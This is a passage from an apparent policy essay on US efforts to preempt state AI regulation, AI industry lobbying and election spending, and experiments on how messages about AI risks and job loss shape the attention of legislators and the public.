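Supporters of preemption argue that because AI products cross state borders, a developer facing fifty different laws might build to the strictest, which would in effect let one state regulate the whole country. They also argue that small companies would be least able to afford the legal work. In 2025, all 50 states considered AI bills, and 38 adopted a total of about 100 measures.

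Opponents of preemption argue that states act when Congress does not. For critics of AI, the states are the most obvious of the alternative venues that Baumgartner and Jones described, and preemption would close that route. If Congress then passed no AI rules of its own, the result would be much like a non-decision, except that Congress would have voted openly for preemption.

In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI. The ban exempted laws that treated AI like comparable software, but it barred states from imposing requirements, including taxes, specifically on AI systems. It would have prevented states from collecting a token tax before 2035, regardless of what happened to employment.

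OpenAI had asked the White House for federal preemption that March. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times* in June, calling ten years far too long for a technology changing so quickly, though he accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected to the moratorium.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that it would undermine her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

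The vote was a defeat for the companies that wanted preemption, and it is the strongest evidence that industry money does not decide every vote in Congress. But the margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was certain to lose, and several of the other 98 senators would probably have accepted the compromise. Blackburn's objection was partly economic, since it concerned performers' livelihoods. Unlike the graduates whom firms have stopped hiring, performers already had a state law to defend and an organised industry behind them.

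### The executive order

Cruz said in September that the moratorium was "not at all dead". An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed that autumn. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Tanglis and O'Grady describe the order as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI.

Because a president cannot cancel state laws by order, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funds from states that had them, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The order listed several kinds of state law that the draft should leave alone, including those on child safety and on states' own purchases of AI, but it did not list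 worker protection laws.

Despite the threat, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act nine days later, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January. The threat may still have discouraged some legislators from proposing new laws, but legislative records would not show this.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the House bill for an economic commission, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal rules in return. The 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill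 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It also included provisions on disclosing AI's part in layoffs and tracking AI's effects on employment.

The draft combined better data on AI and jobs, which the AFL-CIO and its allies had welcomed that spring, with a three-year preemption of state laws. The same groups had asked Congress to leave states free to go further. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Tech Times described a "revolt" involving labour unions and consumer advocates. A safety group also objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

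How much protection workers would lose depends on what counts as a law on AI development. Unemployment insurance, layoff notices and rules for employers would probably survive, because they regulate the companies that use AI. States would have more trouble requiring developers to publish forecasts of which occupations their models could take over, because that rule would regulate the developers themselves. If Congress passed such a suspension in January 2027, it would last until January 2030, four months before Amodei's forecast period ends.

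By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the act or any other general preemption of state AI laws. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but predicted a slow process. Supporters will have to start again in January under Democratic majorities. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue, though it says a federal standard has become possible.

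### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft federal safety bill, which Politico obtained. The draft, as summarised in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), would have outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department test the most advanced models and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if the model posed an immediate danger, defined much as SB 53 defines a catastrophe, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. The bill would override some state laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier.

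Amodei had written in 2025 that a federal standard could replace state ones, so this was not a complete reversal. Critics still thought the replacement was too weak. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the bill could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Others preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the company would change the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

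The four attempts at preemption differ in what they would have given the public in exchange:

| Attempt | State laws affected | Federal rules in exchange | Measures on jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Those the government challenges or penalises | None, but a request for a draft law | None | In force, but cannot cancel laws by itself |
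| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of leading developers | Layoff disclosure and monitoring | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some, including SB 53 | Outside testing and emergency court orders | None reported | Company promised revisions |

Anthropic's draft makes its economic proposals look less urgent. The company evidently has the staff to write a federal bill and the contacts to get it into congressional offices, but it used them for a safety law and is not known to have done the same for a token tax or wage insurance. One could defend this choice, because fear of dangerous models peaked in Washington that autumn and unemployment was low.

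Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture" for cases like this one because it suggests that a regulator began independent and later came under an industry's control. In Carney's view, big business creates the regulations itself, so it has no need to capture them. Anthropic's draft partly fits that description, but a company's bill has no force until legislators adopt it, and criticism made Anthropic retreat before anyone had introduced the draft.

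### Election money

AI companies and their leaders have put far more money into elections than into registered lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and individuals including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, and dark money groups do not disclose their donors. By comparison, the three companies in POGO's analysis had spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

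The largest super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. It wants one national set of AI rules in place of varied state laws, and it supports candidates of both parties. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta has its own super PACs, which focus on state elections.

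The opposing network, Public First, is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It supports transparency rules for developers and limits on chip exports, and opposes preemption unless Congress passes strong safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. The $180 million is therefore spread across funds with different aims. Anthropic's gift is a large exception to what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

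Neither network has made compensation for displaced workers a main issue. A candidate could satisfy either one without a view on what to do if unemployment reached 10 percent. Their dispute over who should regulate AI developers may still shape what candidates talk about, since candidates have limited time and will prepare most carefully for the questions that bring in money or attack ads.

The Campaign Legal Center compares the AI donors to the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, that industry's super PACs spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency, mostly on advertisements about other subjects. Brown lost, and whether or not the money decided the race, other senators could see that opposing the industry might endanger their seats. A super PAC can influence legislators this way without spending anything in their states.

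In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AI was rarely a leading issue in the campaign, Smith notes, although technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the following days. The fall suggests that investors did not think the industry's spending had secured a friendly Congress, but they may have sold for other reasons. Party control is a poor measure of the two networks' success, because both supported Democrats as well as Republicans. The number of races their candidates won is also a poor measure, because a super PAC can build a strong record by backing people who were going to win anyway.

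### Unions, safety funders and threatened professions

Unions have a direct interest in AI's effects on jobs, and have often pursued it at the state level. In 2023 and 2024, the Teamsters persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks. Technology companies opposed the bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that existing regulation was enough. Both bills reached the governor, so the issue was not kept off the agenda, as it would be in a non-decision. The bills covered only one occupation, which is typical of unions because they answer to members who already have jobs.

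Philanthropists who worry about AI safety also try to set the agenda. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that its money was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics complained that the fellows were drawing attention away from present harms and toward extinction and biological weapons, and pointed to the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its defenders could answer that Congress had very few people who understood the technology. If the critics are right, philanthropists as well as AI companies are part of the reason lawmakers have heard more about weapons than about wages.

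Professions that AI threatens may lobby too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers, financial firms and media companies as well as from AI developers. If such a regulator required a licensed lawyer to approve every contract an AI system drafted, for example, lawyers would keep their incomes and clients would pay more. Rules like this might reduce the risk of mass unemployment, but they would protect the professions with the best lobbyists and do little for others, such as call-centre workers.

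### Tests of industry influence

Several researchers have tried to establish how much this activity achieves. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They count a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence.

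Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones AI companies were using. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten, and information management in nine. The media came up in seven, as did policymakers' deference to high-status people. Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none, rather than strict rules that would keep out smaller rivals. But most also thought that US policy had not yet been captured, and the researchers caution against saying that it has been while the debate continues.

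These counts measure what experts believed, and a prepared list may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place before the moratorium, the executive order and the super PACs. Wei and colleagues also asked what AI regulation should try to achieve. Harm prevention came up in 15 interviews and economic security in only one. Experts outside the industry who worried about its influence hardly mentioned economic security as a goal, so companies may not be the reason it is low on the agenda.

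*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined a better-documented channel of influence, the written public comments that US agencies normally have to invite and consider before making a rule. The study collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and used language models to find the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments should have cited many sources.

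Tran and colleagues found the opposite. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies, which relied mostly on websites. Companies were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, and 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Trade associations cited laws and court cases over three times as often as companies did, so businesses may leave legal arguments to their associations.

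The study weakens one theory of regulatory capture but cannot rule out industry influence. A regulator may still give more weight to a two-page comment from OpenAI than to a university's comment with forty footnotes. Few of the 40 proceedings had led to a binding rule, so the researchers could not compare what commenters wanted with what they got. They also removed comments shorter than two pages and copies of form letters, because earlier research suggests that such comments contain little evidence and seldom change rules. One of the form letters came from an animation artist who feared that AI would destroy thousands of middle-class jobs. The excluded comments probably contained much of what ordinary workers told the government about their livelihoods.

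Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles published around major international AI events for known methods of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns, which they compare to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The list is useful for recognising tactics, but it covers only the attempts at influence that journalists noticed, and finding a tactic in an article does not show that it changed a law.

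### Access, agendas and outcomes

The evidence is strongest for the AI industry's access to policymakers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials from the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Few people who fear losing their jobs could arrange such a meeting. Corporate clients had more than four times as many AI lobbyists as all other clients combined.

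It is harder to show that the industry has controlled the agenda. For most of the time since May 2025, companies, safety groups and members of Congress have argued about whether states may regulate AI developers, and economic measures have appeared mainly as additions to larger bills. That suits companies that would rather not discuss a tax on AI. But safety groups and governors also helped keep the argument going, and low unemployment gave legislators a separate reason to put off economic measures.

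Requests for better evidence can also prevent a decision. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They add that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to measure. This applies to AI's effect on hiring. They propose laws that produce evidence, such as reporting duties. If a company opposes a tax on AI because the data are poor but also lobbies against the Hawley-Warner bill, which would collect better data, its concern about evidence is hard to believe.

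There is less evidence that lobbying changed outcomes. The clearest case is California, where legislators cut SB 53's penalties and audits to meet opponents' objections. Tanglis and O'Grady claim that the surge in lobbyists in Washington "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their figures show that the number of lobbyists grew and that Congress passed no major law, but Congress also failed to pass the preemption that many of those lobbyists wanted. Federal inaction still favours companies wherever states have not acted either. Almost no state has acted on job loss, and none taxes AI to support displaced workers, so companies that oppose such a tax have not yet had to defeat one.

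## Experiments on what makes legislators and the public pay attention

Researchers can test whether a message changes people's priorities by sending different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing the responses. Lobbying reports and counts of news articles cannot show this, because nobody can observe what the same legislator or voter would have thought without the message. A handful of researchers have run such experiments with messages about AI, mostly on members of the public, but one large experiment tested legislators' offices.

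### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) compares emails that told a story, emails that offered expert information, and control emails that only introduced the think tank. The emails presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

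Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, so the experiment does not show that stories work better than facts. It is evidence against the idea that only experts can interest legislators in a technical subject.

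Both percentages are relative increases. If 10 percent of the control offices engaged, a 34 percent increase would raise that to 13.4 percent, or about one extra office for every 30 emails. If only 2 percent engaged, it would rise to about 2.7 percent, or about one for every 150 emails.

Legislators responded equally to the economic and ethical emails, regardless of party. But the economic emails were about competition between countries, which is usually an argument for enabling AI development. None of the examples Schiff and Schiff describe warned of mass unemployment or falling tax revenue, so the experiment can't show how legislators would respond to such a warning.

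### From a click to a vote

A click shows that an email interested someone in the office, possibly an assistant. Registering for a webinar is better evidence of interest because it means setting aside time, but a legislator might attend to prepare arguments against regulation. Neither action shows that the legislator changed position on a bill.

An earlier experiment came closer to measuring legislative decisions. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the work involved meeting about 75 legislators in a Southern state and briefing them on a total of 16 real bills to see how the information changed their positions. A similar test for AI would need an actual bill, such as one extending unemployment benefits, and a record of who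 later co-sponsored or voted for it.

Clicks could also understate a message's influence. The Niskanen Center says lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so an email that persuaded one respected committee member might change several votes. Schiff and Schiff would still count only one engaged office.

Legislators know much more about AI now than they did in 2021. In the first part of 2026, legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states that had not yet legislated on AI, which suggests that the same emails would have less effect today. They also found more engagement in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, so the part-time legislatures that most need outside information were the hardest to reach.

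### Extinction and other harms

Many critics of AI companies argue that predictions of human extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

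Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

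The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings, compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, three or four of those would still pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after they adjusted for this.

| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
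| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. The best evidence that it distracted them is a 0.42-point fall in that concern in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger June sample. In June, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

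*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because a participant could rate every danger 9 out of 10, while a committee that spends an afternoon on biological weapons cannot also spend it on wages. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

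Chueri and Törnberg found that the share of parliamentary speeches on AI that dealt with work nearly doubled by early 2026. If talk of extinction had been crowding out talk of jobs, that share should have fallen after 2023. The study's data end in April, before attention in Washington and London shifted towards safety that autumn. Even that shift might not reduce the total time legislators spend on AI and work, because interest in one danger can lead them to ask about others.

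Hoes and Gilardi counted job losses among AI's immediate harms, so their result is some evidence that stories about extinction do not make people forget about employment. They did not test economic catastrophe, and the result may not extend to it. Like extinction, a collapse in consumer demand is speculative and in the future, but it would consist of familiar events such as layoffs and missed mortgage payments. Participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups in the statistical analysis, and it is unclear which group ratings of a collapse would fall into.

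### Nearer deadlines

Dario Amodei's warning was about the next few years. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes people more worried. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group, the control, read no date.

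In an experiment by Menon and Zhang, three groups read forecasts with different dates, and a control group read none. Nearer dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for a basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, the three groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption.

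That explanation is plausible, but the result does not prove that a distant date is more alarming than a near one. With only about 600 people in each group, the answers to a yes-or-no question can easily differ by five percentage points by chance, so the 2026 group may have been nearly as worried as the 2060 group. The control group had also seen more than a year of news about ChatGPT and jobs, so a short text had less to add.

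If people do doubt forecasts with near dates, a forecast like Amodei's may attract headlines more effectively than it persuades readers. The doubters have been right so far about 2026. If the predicted event doesn't happen by the stated date, people could also become less willing to believe the next warning.

A longer, more personal message can make a distant risk feel much closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment (1,007 people), the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other (894 people), it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups either read an expert-written story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

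The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the expert-written ones did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). But the personal stories raised support for policy by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, and by 0.54 for satellite security. Compared with unrelated writing, they raised support by 0.67 for satellite security and by 0.10 for science funding, though the increase for science funding could have been chance.

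Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger change on satellites because the subject is less polarising. In the science experiment, people who knew little about the issue also changed their views more. Neither experiment was about AI's risks, but job loss is a familiar subject, and many people already have opinions about welfare and regulation. Personal stories about job loss might therefore make people more worried without making them much more willing to support a tax or a benefit.

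*Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Heinrich and Witko, 2025) found that news about jobs had a modest average effect on support for AI regulation. Participants in the survey experiment received information about technology's effect on either routine or white-collar work, to test whether they reacted more strongly when their own kind of job was at risk. People who knew more about technology responded strongly to the information about AI. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that opinions on unfamiliar issues are easier to influence, because someone can understand computers well and never have thought about regulating them.

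### Which stories people choose

In most of these experiments, participants read whatever the researchers gave them. Outside an experiment, people choose what to read, and many would skip an article about AI and the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, Tobias Heinrich, Allison Archer and Chris Witko use two linked experiments in the UK and the US to study this choice. They vary what happens to companies that participants know from their own region, and examine which stories people want to read and how the stories change their feelings about AI.

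They hypothesize in a conference abstract that layoffs will attract readers and shape opinion whether the company is prospering or failing, but the abstract reports no results. There is a good deal of evidence that bad news in general attracts readers. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, studied the choices of about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews over six months and found that negativity bias varied between individuals.

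If Heinrich and colleagues are right, editors who want readers will choose a story about layoffs at a well-known company over a forecast about tax revenue. They will also tend to miss firms that stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper is advocacy as well as research, since it aims to find messages that build support for regulation and two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation. But the authors take existential risk seriously, so they are less likely to have designed the test to make that message fail.

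### Public concern from 2024 to 2026

American workers became more worried about losing their jobs to AI in 2025. The Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2025) reports that 5 percent of workers in a national survey had this concern in December 2024, and its *Worker survey* reports just over 10 percent a year later. The survey reaches about 1,300 household heads. Even if only 900 of them were working, a rise that large would be unlikely to occur by chance.

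The increase appeared in nearly all industries, age groups and levels of education. Among people with doctorates, the share rose from zero to 14 percent, but this is a small group, so a few people could account for the rise. Workers who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive were the most likely to fear for their jobs. Those who strongly agreed and those who strongly disagreed felt safer.

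Many more people expected AI to harm others. In December 2025, 60 percent expected AI-related layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry, six times the share who feared for their own job. Some of this gap may be optimism about one's own prospects, but the same person can reasonably give both answers. If AI eliminated a tenth of the jobs in every industry, there would be layoffs in every industry, but nine in ten workers would keep their jobs.

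*What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed 6,224 people and measured personal worry about AI separately from worry about its effects on society. People who work mainly for the money were the most concerned about society, while people who care most about status were worried about their own jobs but less concerned about everyone else.

When national polls ask about the country in general, most respondents worry about work. Particle.news' *Reuters/Ipsos* reports that 71 percent of 4,446 US adults polled in August 2025 feared that AI would permanently eliminate too many jobs. In the same poll, 77 percent worried about political chaos, 66 percent about relationships and 61 percent about energy use, so the results may partly reflect a tendency to agree with any worry on a list. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a 2026 poll in which 64 percent doubted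 that AI would benefit everybody. In families with incomes of $50,000 or less, 55 percent were at least somewhat worried about AI replacing their jobs.

Few polls ask about catastrophe, but *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a Swedish survey that did. Roughly a third of respondents expected AI to lead to mass unemployment, and similar numbers expected it to damage democracy or to produce uncontrollable superintelligent machines. Nearly half belonged to a group that was mostly optimistic about AI.

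Hazra and colleagues and the Citrini essay both argue that demand could collapse partly because people who fear for their jobs will save more and spend less. The Boston Fed's findings suggest that fear of AI is not yet making Americans save more. In both years of the survey, worried workers were more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings, and the share of all workers expecting to save less rose from 11 to 21 percent. The Boston Fed researchers suggest that worried workers may already have been short of money. Among people struggling to afford what they had bought the previous year, those who feared AI were twice as likely to expect to save less as those who did not. However, the survey measured expectations rather than actual saving, and households without savings would have to cut spending sharply if they did lose their jobs.

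### Why concern has produced more debate than law

Public discussion seems to influence what American policymakers talk about. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff used statistical models of messages over time and found that the issues the public raised about AI predicted what federal policymakers raised later, but only when the public discussed AI's economic side. Public discussion of ethics had no comparable effect. This helps explain why legislators have talked more about AI and work as concern has grown. However, the economic side includes growth and competition as well as jobs, and the public may simply react to the same news faster than officials do.

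Many people are concerned about AI, but they give other problems higher priority. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, which found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Some of those who chose unemployment may have been thinking of job losses from AI. A survey like this gives legislators good reason to discuss jobs, but little reason to design a policy specifically for people who lose them to AI.

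Voters have also not agreed on what they want. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, greater worry did not increase support for any of the remedies. A politician who cannot tell which remedy would please worried voters can respond by holding a hearing or creating a commission.

Party competition has not forced a decision either. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to study why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue, even though many people expect it to transform the economy. Parties often take up an issue when they think it will divide their opponents or win voters from them, but polarisation could also make it harder to pass laws, particularly in the US Senate.

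Finally, stories about one person can create pressure that forecasts do not. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings of extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports linked a teenager's suicide to conversations with a chatbot. The reports named the boy, Adam Raine, and many parents could imagine his family's loss, but a slowdown in hiring rarely produces such a story.
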